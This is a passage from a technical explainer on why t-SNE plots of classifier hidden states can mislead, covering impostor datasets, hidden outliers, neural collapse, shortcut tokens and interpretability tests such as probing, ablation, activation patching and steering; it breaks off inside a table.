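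The curve 1 / (1 + distance²) is a Student t-distribution, which gives t-SNE its "t". It addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, which is that a flat map has too little room for all the points at a moderate distance. In ten dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by only 4. An earlier method, SNE, used a Gaussian on the map as well, and the many moderately distant points pulled one another into the middle. The Student curve falls more slowly, which lets these points sit much farther apart. For their similarity to be one hundredth that of two coinciding points, two points must be about 2.1 apart on a Gaussian map and about 9.9 apart on a Student map. Some of the white space between clusters therefore comes from the method itself.

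Real collections rarely allow an exact match. The algorithm starts from random positions near the centre and moves the points in small steps. Apart from a step size and some momentum, point i moves by

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

Point j attracts point i if the two are less similar in the map than in the data, and repels it if they are more similar. During the first steps, the algorithm multiplies all the data similarities (the p's) by a constant, which strengthens the attraction. This "early exaggeration" pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can easily move around one another. The constant was 4 in the original experiments and is 12 in a widely used later version.

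### Distances, sizes and densities

t-SNE preserves much of the information about which points are neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton applied a variant of it to 6,000 images of handwritten digits and guessed each digit from its nearest neighbour. The guess was wrong for 5.13% of the images when they used the two-dimensional map and for 5.75% when they used the original 784 pixels.

t-SNE preserves larger distances much less well, because it weights each pair's error by pᵢⱼ. It therefore penalizes separating neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If a pair has p = 0.1 and the map gives it q = 0.001, its term in the divergence is 0.1 × log(100) = 0.46. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.1, the term is about −0.005. The second error increases the total divergence only because the q's must sum to 1, so a surplus for one pair leaves less for the others.

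The probabilities also contain almost no information about how far apart distant clusters are. With σ = 5, a point at distance 50 has a Gaussian value of about 10⁻²², and one at distance 100 has about 10⁻⁸⁷, both effectively zero. If a map places business news closer to politics than to sport, the reason may be a real similarity or the random starting positions. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that t-SNE generally distorts global distances and large-scale geometry.

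Cluster sizes and densities are unreliable because σᵢ adapts to each point's surroundings. Suppose a collection contains 100 nearly identical complaints and, far from them, 100 varied reviews arranged in the same pattern but spread ten times as widely. The search makes σᵢ ten times as large for the reviews, so the neighbour probabilities within the two groups are the same, and the map can show two clusters of equal size and density.

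Even points that are close together on the map may not have been close in the original data. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) prove that any method that squeezes a large number of random points from a high-dimensional sphere into a limited flat area will put almost every point right next to some point that wasn't originally close to it.

### What the settings change

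At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. With n points, a perplexity of n − 1 or more spreads the probability equally over all the other points, and Li and Mossel prove that the best map then puts every point on the same spot. Useful values lie in between, and larger ones show more of the overall arrangement. In one test on data with a known structure, *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) found that the complete structure began to appear only when the perplexity exceeded 30% of the number of points. For 2,000 reviews, that would be 600, far above the usual range. Another suggestion is to set the perplexity to roughly the expected cluster size, but people often make the plot because they don't know that size.

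The random seed determines the starting positions, so t-SNE can get stuck in different arrangements with different seeds. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, ran a standard version on points along a straight line. The line got tangled in the early steps, and later steps couldn't untangle it.

Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of their maps varied little between runs, and they see little harm in making several and keeping the best. But "best" is hard to define, because a map with a lower divergence can show the clusters less well, as Haridas and Murray (2026) report in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* and Yang and colleagues had observed earlier. Haridas and Murray also argue that, for data spread evenly in all directions, the forces balance on infinitely many different maps, including some with clusters that the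 data lack. Their proof depends on two conjectures, and the algorithm might not reach any of these maps.

Starting t-SNE from a PCA projection instead of random positions often improves the large-scale arrangement. Kobak and Linderman compared t-SNE with UMAP, a popular alternative that also works by attraction and repulsion and has a reputation for showing global structure better. *Statistical embedding* (2021) reports that they found the two methods did about equally well from an informative start and equally badly from a random one. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) also got much worse UMAP maps from random starts, and changing the other settings didn't fix them. So the overall layout of such a map seems to come largely from the starting positions. A fixed start also makes the plot identical every time, but that isn't evidence that the layout is right.

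### True clusters usually appear

There are good theoretical reasons to expect t-SNE to reveal real clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during early exaggeration, the points of a cluster contract towards one another exponentially fast if the neighbour probabilities between them are high enough and the step size suits the exaggeration factor. Their proof does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same place, though they consider this extremely unlikely.

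Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap for data that meet two conditions. First, the distances within each cluster must be nearly equal. For some number b, every squared distance in the cluster is at least b / (1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b. Second, squared distances between clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b. If both conditions hold, t-SNE with a random start has a probability of at least 0.99 of producing a map on which every point is at least twice as far from any point in another cluster as from any point in its own.

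The conditions are less demanding than they look. If the distances within clusters are very regular, γ can be tiny, and the clusters need hardly any separation. For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the centres only need to be roughly d^¼ apart, even though each cluster has a radius of about d^½. For BERT hidden states, which have 768 dimensions, this means centres about 5 apart for clusters with a radius of about 28, ignoring constants and logarithms.

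However, the theorem requires unusual settings. For two clusters of 1,000 reviews each, the exaggeration factor would have to be well above 1,400 and well below 2,000, which is hardly possible and very far from the usual 12. The theorem also describes the map right after early exaggeration, but people publish the map they get after many further steps. Li and Mossel found in their experiments that the two can differ considerably. Haridas and Murray report that Yang and colleagues found real data sets, not covered by the theorem, whose clear clusters t-SNE failed to show at any perplexity they tried.

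### The same plot from barely separated data

Under these guarantees, clusters in the data will appear in the map. Readers of a plot have to reason in the opposite direction, from the map to the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that readers can't infer from the plot how strong the clusters in the data are.

To see why, we can give each of the four reviews an extra coordinate of its own, which is √5,000 (about 70.7) for that review and 0 for the other three. Any two reviews now differ by √5,000 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 to their squared distance. The squared distances become 10,001 within a pair and 10,100 between pairs.

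In the neighbour probabilities, the addition cancels. Each exponential becomes

exp(−(d² + 10,000) / 2σ²) = exp(−10,000 / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²),

and the first factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. This is true for every σ, so the search for a perplexity of 2 again ends at 5.08, and the probabilities are again 0.773 and 0.1135. All later steps use only these probabilities, so the same starting positions lead to the same map, with two spots 2.41 units apart.

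| | Original reviews | With the extra coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a pair | 1 | 10,001 |
| Squared distance between pairs | 100 | 10,100 |
| Distance within a pair | 1 | 100.005 |
| Distance between pairs | 10 | 100.499 |
| Silhouette score of the data | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Distance between the two spots on the map | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Silhouette score of the map | 1 | 1 |

In the original data, reviews with different labels were ten times as far apart as reviews with the same label. Now they are only 0.5% farther apart. The silhouette score in the table is a common measure of this separation. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect clusters and 0 means no separation.

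Bergam and colleagues' theorem covers every data set whose clusters each have at least two points. For any ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose silhouette score is ε times the original's and from which t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps at every perplexity. In the example, ε is 0.005 / 0.9, or about 0.006, and increasing the constant can make it arbitrarily small. The theorem allows n points up to n − 1 dimensions. The example fits within this limit, although it seems to need many more dimensions, because four points span at most three dimensions and can be rotated into that space without changing any distance.

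The result is consistent with Arora and colleagues' guarantee, which already applied to barely separated clusters. Adding a large constant makes the distances within each cluster more nearly equal, which allows a smaller γ. For 2,000 reviews with squared distances of 10,001 and 10,100, a γ of 0.001 satisfies both of the guarantee's distance conditions.

The plot of the impostor is partly right. Adding a constant to the distances doesn't change their order, so each review's nearest neighbour still has the same label. But the plot doesn't show whether that neighbour is ten times closer than the other reviews or 0.5% closer. Anyone who wants to claim that a model "clearly separates" two classes should therefore compute the distances in the original space.

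High-dimensional noise has much the same effect as private coordinates and may seem less contrived. If every hidden state contains many small random components, they add nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more uniform, but the t-SNE plots stayed about the same. They acknowledge that this stability can be an advantage, because it may help t-SNE find a real pattern in noisy data.

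They also made an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor cells are hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor data are much weaker. Verma turns this into a quiz in the slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, which show plots of handwritten digits and iris flowers next to plots of their impostors.

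Many people first use PCA to reduce the data to 30 or 50 dimensions, so the cancellation is no longer exact. But when Bergam and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

### Small changes, different plots

t-SNE can also produce very different maps from nearly identical data. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce from n points can also come from two data sets whose squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by any smaller margin. The proof again uses impostors. With a large enough constant, the impostor of any data set is almost a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart, so all the impostors are almost the same. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 nearly equidistant points, which produced strikingly different pictures after changes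 of at most 1%.

The theorem concerns changes designed to produce particular pictures, so it doesn't mean that random errors of 1% would usually change a plot greatly. It matters most when all the distances between points are similar, which is common in high-dimensional data.

Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the plot no longer showed the clusters. In such data, the mean is only about 0.7 times as far from each point as the other points are, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point and takes up much of their neighbour probability.

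They repeated this with RoBERTa vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 "poison" points, made by averaging parts of the data, halved the map's silhouette score. They designed these points to do damage, so the experiment shows how fragile a plot can be but doesn't measure how often ordinary plots fail.

### Why outliers disappear

Suppose a page of computer code ends up in a collection of film reviews. Its hidden state might be far from all the others, but t-SNE would not show this by placing it very far away on the map. Its neighbour probabilities must sum to 1, so some of the reviews become its neighbours however far away they are, and its pᵢⱼ values add up to at least 1/(2n). If the map placed it very far away, its qᵢⱼ values would be almost zero, and the attraction would pull it back in.

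Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced this lower limit because an outlier's position would otherwise have hardly any effect on the divergence, and the algorithm could put the outlier almost anywhere.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1. They prove that on a finished t-SNE map of a large collection, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, even if it was 1,000 in the data. In practice it was rarely above 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

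A PCA plot of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while a t-SNE plot mixed them in. Adding about 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, half as many as there were articles, left the five topics looking as well separated in the t-SNE plot as before. A tidy t-SNE plot is therefore no evidence that a collection is free of unusual texts.

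### PCA and UMAP on the same points

PCA would distinguish the two versions of the four reviews. It rotates the data and keeps the two directions with the most variation, so it doesn't stretch any distances. On the original reviews, it can draw a rectangle about 10 units long and 0.7 wide, with one pair at each end. With the extra coordinates, it can draw a rectangle of 71.4 by 70.7, which is nearly a square and shows no pairs. (Several second directions are equally good here, and others would give different shapes.)

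With many reviews, the PCA picture alone is less of a safeguard. For two clusters of 1,000 reviews with the same distances, the direction between the clusters stands out even after we add the private coordinates, because it is the only direction that all the reviews share. But PCA also gives the share of the total variation along each direction, which a t-SNE plot does not. For the direction between the clusters, that share is 98% in the original data and only 0.5% in the impostor.

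PCA can do the opposite and hide clusters that exist. Ten clusters at equal distances from one another need nine dimensions, and a PCA plot shows only two of those dimensions. When Arora and colleagues plotted ten overlapping Gaussian clusters with both methods, PCA merged them into one mass, while t-SNE separated them.

UMAP is no better than t-SNE at distinguishing the two versions of the four reviews. It subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour from its distances to its neighbours and rescales the results, so it assigns both versions the same neighbour weights. On the blood cells, where the distances are less regular, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP moved some clusters around but made the impostor look about as clustered as the real data. A single poison point damaged UMAP's plot less than t-SNE's, although several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP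 also hid distant outliers and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE usually left them at the edge.

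## What do clusters in a plot of a classifier's hidden states show?

Suppose a t-SNE plot of a sentiment classifier's last hidden states has two clean clusters, one of positive reviews and one of negative reviews, and the clusters also exist in the original space. Almost any accurate classifier would produce such a plot because of how its final layer works.

A BERT classifier with two labels predicts "positive" if the difference between the labels' scores, (w₊ − w₋) · h, is above zero. Here h is the classification token's last hidden state, and w₊ and w₋ are the final layer's rows for "positive" and "negative". This rule divides the space of hidden states in two with a flat boundary. If the positive reviews lay in two groups with the negative ones between them, no final layer could label them all correctly, so the earlier layers have to move all the positive reviews to one side.

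Training keeps increasing the separation even after every label is right, because the loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, keeps falling. Raising the score difference from 3 to 6 raises that probability from 0.95 to 0.998 and lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. Normalisation keeps the length of h roughly fixed, and training usually penalises large weights. Under these limits, the score difference is largest when h points in the same direction as w₊ − w₋. The loss would be lowest if all positive reviews had the same hidden state and all negative reviews had the opposite one.

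Papyan and colleagues found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) that image classifiers approach this ideal if trained for long enough. In neural collapse, the hidden states of all training examples with the same label converge to one point, and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved that the best solutions for very deep transformers are close to collapsed if training penalises large weights and all labels are equally common. They also trained small transformers with 2 to 34 layers on IMDB reviews, and the deeper ones collapsed more. For feed-forward steps with two layers, like BERT's, the proof requires a penalty that weakens as the network gets deeper. The experiments ran for 5,000 passes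 through the data, while people often fine-tune BERT for only three to five.

Three passes of fine-tuning can already change the hidden states a lot. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) divided BERT's hidden states for questions with 50 possible labels into non-overlapping groups, each containing only one label. They needed 162 groups before fine-tuning and 51 after, close to the minimum of 50. On four word-level tasks whose labels were already separable, fine-tuning moved the groups farther apart.

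### The accuracy score again

A plot of the last layer therefore mostly repeats the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier labels about 93% of 1,000 test reviews correctly, about 70 hidden states lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and many of them will appear as dots of the wrong colour. A table of correct and incorrect predictions gives the exact counts. If the compact clusters in *NDT* come from the last layer, they add little evidence beyond the accuracy score.

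Some people colour the points by the predicted label instead of the true one, which makes the argument circular. The classifier computes its prediction from h, so the colours only show which side of the boundary each point is on. A classifier that mislabelled half the reviews could produce an equally clean plot.

Plots of training texts are even less informative. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) trained image classifiers on random labels, and the hidden states of the larger networks, which memorised every label, still separated by label. The same paper trained networks on the correct labels with three different algorithms. The hidden states always collapsed into tight clusters, one per label, but accuracy on new images differed noticeably between the algorithms. Zhou and Srikumar's results also suggest plotting training and test texts separately.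 They measured how well the distances between label groups in the training texts correlated with those in the test texts. In a small version of BERT, fine-tuning lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.72 for parts of speech and from 0.82 to 0.44 for the functions of prepositions.

### Two classifiers with the same plot

Suppose a faulty script has added the token "#1" to every positive review in a collection and "#0" to every negative one. We train two classifiers on these reviews, and both label every review correctly. One uses opinion words such as "dull" and "wonderful", while the other uses only the added token.

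If both classifiers have fully collapsed, they can have the same last hidden state for every review, say 5 along some direction for the positive reviews and −5 for the negative ones. Their t-SNE plots will then be identical if t-SNE starts from the same positions, and so will their PCA plots and every distance in the original space. Even a perfect map wouldn't show why either classifier chose a label, because the last hidden states no longer contain the reason.

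Changing the text shows what each classifier relies on. Replacing "#1" with "#0" in "slow but never dull #1" leaves the first classifier's prediction at "positive" but switches the second one's to "negative". We could also plot reviews without planted tokens. The first classifier would still separate positive reviews from negative ones, but the second couldn't, because it relies on the tokens. Its accuracy would also drop to about 50%, so we could detect the problem without the plot.

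Bastings and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on ordinary reviews and on data with planted tokens. The classifiers trained on ordinary data were 93.1% accurate on the short SST reviews and 93.5% accurate on IMDB. Training on data with planted tokens lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by an average of only 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively, but only the classifiers trained this way could use the tokens. The researchers didn't plot the hidden states, but because the accuracies were so similar, plots of the ordinary reviews would probably have looked much alike for both kinds of classifier.

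Classifiers also learn shortcuts like this when nobody has planted them. Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A cluster of negative reviews in a plot of such a classifier's hidden states would look like evidence that it had learned to recognize criticism, even though it had classified some of those reviews by their numerical ratings.

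### Patterns that change with the dataset

People often interpret a plot by reading a few texts from a cluster and naming what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how easily this can go wrong. They took the classification token's last hidden state from BERT, without fine-tuning, for 624,712 sentences from four datasets. For each of several neurons (single entries among the hidden state's 768), they read the ten sentences with the highest values.

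Neuron 221 seemed to respond to a different, easily interpreted pattern in each of three datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Across all four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

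Both annotators found a pattern about as often in the top sentences for random directions (82% of sets) as in those for neurons (80%), but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest out in any direction will probably have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest out in a given direction differ between datasets. Some of the patterns also depended on the annotator, since one found about three times as many per set as another.

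Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. It did for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce.

The study concerned directions, but naming a cluster after ten of its members carries the same risk, because neighbouring texts nearly always share something. In a fine-tuned classifier, the direction w₊ − w₋ determines the label on any dataset, but the features of the text that move a review along it can change, as with the planted token.

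### How people use these plots

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis systems published since 2008. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. About 44% of the papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method. One paper justified using t-SNE by claiming that it is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is a reason to expect different maps from different starting positions.

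Earlier experiments and user studies suggest that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, densities or how well classes separate. Class separation matters most here because people often use it to explain how a trained model distinguishes its labels. Researchers have often used the two methods for the unsuitable tasks too, and continued to do so after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

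Jeon and colleagues show that misuse is common, but not how often it led to a wrong conclusion. They counted a paper as misusing a method if the method didn't suit the task, and they didn't reanalyse the data. Their list of suitable tasks is also debatable. Since t-SNE hides extreme outliers, it seems safer for finding texts between two clusters than for finding texts unlike all the others.

Interviews with 12 researchers who use these methods help explain the misuse. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive picture with well-separated clusters, and four said they did so without understanding them. Five had chosen t-SNE or UMAP because colleagues recommended it. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything else.

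Eight experts on these methods then explained why so many warnings had failed. They said the subject is hard to learn, even from surveys written to teach it. Five blamed the convenience of t-SNE and UMAP software, since the alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with clear clusters. Jeon and colleagues reluctantly propose software that chooses the method and settings for each task, though they worry that its users would learn even less. Such software would make plots more accurate, but readers still couldn't use them to tell the two sentiment classifiers apart.

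In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a recent and mostly careful study, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used PCA and UMAP to plot what attention and feed-forward steps add to the hidden states of two decoders, GPT-2 and LLaMa. They found that the two kinds of output occupy separate regions. After a reviewer raised concerns about stability, they repeated the UMAP runs, and the separation appeared every time. In some LLaMa plots, however, a few outliers squeezed all the other points into a small area.

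Ning and colleagues then examined these outliers in the original space. Two that nearly overlapped on the map, and so looked like near-duplicates, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which means they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

Their PCA plots deserve more caution because they show averages over 64 or 128 passages, which removes much of the variation within each group and makes the groups look more distinct. The UMAP plots used individual states, but UMAP tends to exaggerate separation. The paper doesn't measure the separation in the original space or compare it with an untrained network, where attention and feed-forward outputs might also differ. Still, the conclusion is modest, and the separation is probably real.

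### Checking a plot

The most important check is to measure the separation in the original space, because t-SNE can create or exaggerate it. Súkeník and colleagues' main measure of collapse works well for this. It divides the average squared distance from each hidden state to its label's mean by the average squared distance from the label means to the overall mean, so it is 0 when collapse is complete. It is 0.01 and 1.96 for the two versions of the four reviews, although their t-SNE maps are the same.

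Anyone who discusses individual points should also check whether the map preserved their neighbours. One way is to find each text's ten nearest neighbours in the original space and count how many are also among its ten nearest on the map. If the average is six, the score is 0.6, while placing 2,000 texts at random would give about 0.005. A high score means that most neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the original space. It doesn't show whether the map exaggerates gaps, since both versions of the four reviews preserve each review's nearest neighbour.

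Running t-SNE with several random seeds and perplexities shows whether a cluster depends on the starting positions or the settings. Plotting 12 layers with five seeds and five perplexities produces 300 maps, and it is best to publish all of them rather than a selection. Even if the maps agree, the clusters may be weak, because t-SNE can exaggerate them in the same way every time.

Repeating an analysis on an untrained network shows how much of a pattern has nothing to do with training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar test on a BERT with random weights, which processed 300 sentences from IMDB. Some directions in the model's averaged hidden states appeared to correlate with sentiment, and a simple probe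 could predict the sentiment somewhat better than chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the apparent correlations. The probe can beat chance because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the average still carries information about which words a sentence contains.

A cluster in a fine-tuned BERT's hidden states may have existed before fine-tuning, so it is worth plotting the same model before that step too. In Zhou and Srikumar's experiment, a probe could identify the type of question with 85% accuracy before fine-tuning and 90% after.

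To estimate how much separation would arise by chance, one can shuffle the labels of the finished hidden states many times and recompute the separation each time. Training a new classifier on shuffled labels is a stricter test because it checks the whole procedure. The training texts may still form perfect clusters, as they did for the image classifiers with random labels, but new texts shouldn't separate by their true labels any better than they did before fine-tuning. If they do, the procedure has a flaw, such as test texts that were also in the training data.

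Testing an interpretation on a second dataset shows whether it holds beyond the first. The two datasets should differ in ways that might matter, such as source, topic or formatting. The classifier that relies on "#1" would pass every other check, and it would pass this one too if both datasets came from the same faulty script.

### What plots are good for

A plot can help find mislabelled texts. If a review labelled "negative" lies deep among the positive ones, either the classifier or the label is wrong, and reading the review will often show which. This works better with texts not in the training data, because a classifier that has memorised a wrong label will put the review in the cluster for that label, where it won't stand out.

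Plots can also reveal subgroups that share a label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), researchers merged ten image categories into five labels and trained classifiers on them. At some point in training, the hidden states formed ten clusters, one for each original category, before collapsing into five. So someone looking for subgroups should plot hidden states from earlier in training, and probably from earlier layers, as well as from the last layer of the finished classifier.

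Suppose a plot of a classifier's hidden states shows a small, separate cluster of negative reviews, and nearly all of them contain a rating like "3 out of 10". This suggests that the classifier may be relying on the ratings. To test this, one can delete the ratings, or change them to "9 out of 10", and see whether the predictions change.

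## When does a pattern inside the model support a causal claim?

Changing "3 out of 10" to "9 out of 10" tests whether a classifier relies on the ratings in reviews. Any pattern in the hidden states needs a similar test, because a network can hold information that it doesn't use.

The last layer of a two-label BERT classifier is the simplest case. The label depends only on (w₊ − w₋) · h, so only one direction in the 768-dimensional space of hidden states affects it. Suppose hidden states had just two numbers and w₊ − w₋ were (1.5, 0). One review mentions an actor and has the state (2, 5), while another doesn't and has the state (2, −5). A probe can tell them apart using the second number. But the difference between the label scores is 3 for both, so both have a 0.95 probability of being positive, whatever the second number is.

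### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe can also succeed mainly by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by comparing probes on two tasks. In the first, a probe predicts each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. In the second, the control task, each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

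| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and the linear probe scored 97.2%, but the largest probe could also learn an arbitrary labelling of the words almost perfectly. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

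*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on the random tags. The probing method it introduces scored 74.48% on them, which would make that method the least selective in the paper, contrary to the paper's other results. The objection seems right, because a probe has to recognise a word from its hidden state before it can recall the word's random tag. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second, so selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

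A control can also rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states would help a language model if copied into another run. States from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls. For film reviews, one could shuffle labels only among reviews of similar length.

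### Removing the information

Even a very selective probe shows only that the hidden states encode a property. To test whether BERT uses that property, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes it from the hidden states and measures how well BERT still predicts words.

They train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions it relies on, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until a new probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Deleting a single direction u of length 1 replaces h with h − (u · h)u. In the example with the actor, deleting (0, 1) turns both states into (2, 0), and the probability of "positive" stays at 0.95.

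Deleting directions can hurt a model's performance whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the model can see the word it has to predict. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
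|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may still use it in earlier layers. The information may also matter more when the word is hidden, since deletion then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends, slightly more than random deletion did.

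The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, where deleting the property did far more damage than deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues' experiment hardly supports their conclusion that grammatical relations are also important. They deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting random ones was almost as harmful. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either deletion.

This method removes only information that a linear probe can find. A harmless deletion is good evidence that the rest of the network doesn't need the property in linear form, but a later layer might still recover the property in some other way and use it.

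### Removing a head or swapping a state

Removing an attention head tests a part of the network instead of a property. A layer adds its heads' outputs to the hidden state (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so removing a head means replacing its term in this sum and then running the rest of the network. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two common replacements: zeros (zero ablation) and the head's average output over many texts (mean ablation).

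The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the result a lot. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score for "positive" on an average review and 1.2 on "slow but never dull". If we ignore later layers, zero ablation lowers this review's score by 1.2 and mean ablation lowers it by 0.2. The smaller drop is a better measure of how much the head explains why this review came out positive, because the head adds almost as much to the score on an average review.

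Activation patching uses a state from another text as the replacement:

1. Run the network on a source text and save one internal state, such as a head's output or a token's hidden state.
2. Run it on a base text, but insert the saved state in the same place.
3. Let the later layers run normally, and compare the output with the normal output for the base text.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of saving a state while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the state probably carries information about the landmark's location.

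The size of the effect is easier to interpret as a share of what changing the whole text would do. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, do this for film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is a decoder that continues the review with a word such as "terrible" or "great". If z is the score of the source text's answer minus that of the base text's answer, then

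share = (z_patched − z_base) / (z_source − z_base).

Patching every position in a layer gives a share of exactly 1, because the later layers then receive only information from the source text. Patching just the adjective or just the verb in an early layer gave a share of about half.

Patching the classification token's last hidden state in a BERT classifier would also always give a score of 1, however the classifier works, so that score is not evidence of where the classifier detects criticism.

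### Steering along a curve

Steering moves a hidden state gradually instead of swapping it. Most researchers move it in a straight line, for example from the average state of negative reviews towards that of positive ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a curve that follows the natural hidden states works better.

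Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged a late layer's hidden states across questions with the same correct answer. They reduced the states to 64 dimensions with PCA, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, the curve is a loop with the days in order. The model's output probabilities also form a loop, because when it answers "Friday" it gives small probabilities to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along the hidden-state loop had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output loop, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the hidden states.

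This is only an observation, so they intervened by replacing the hidden state with 50 successive points on a path from one day to another, either along the loop or in a straight line. They then measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs.

| Questions about | Average deviation, curve | Average deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
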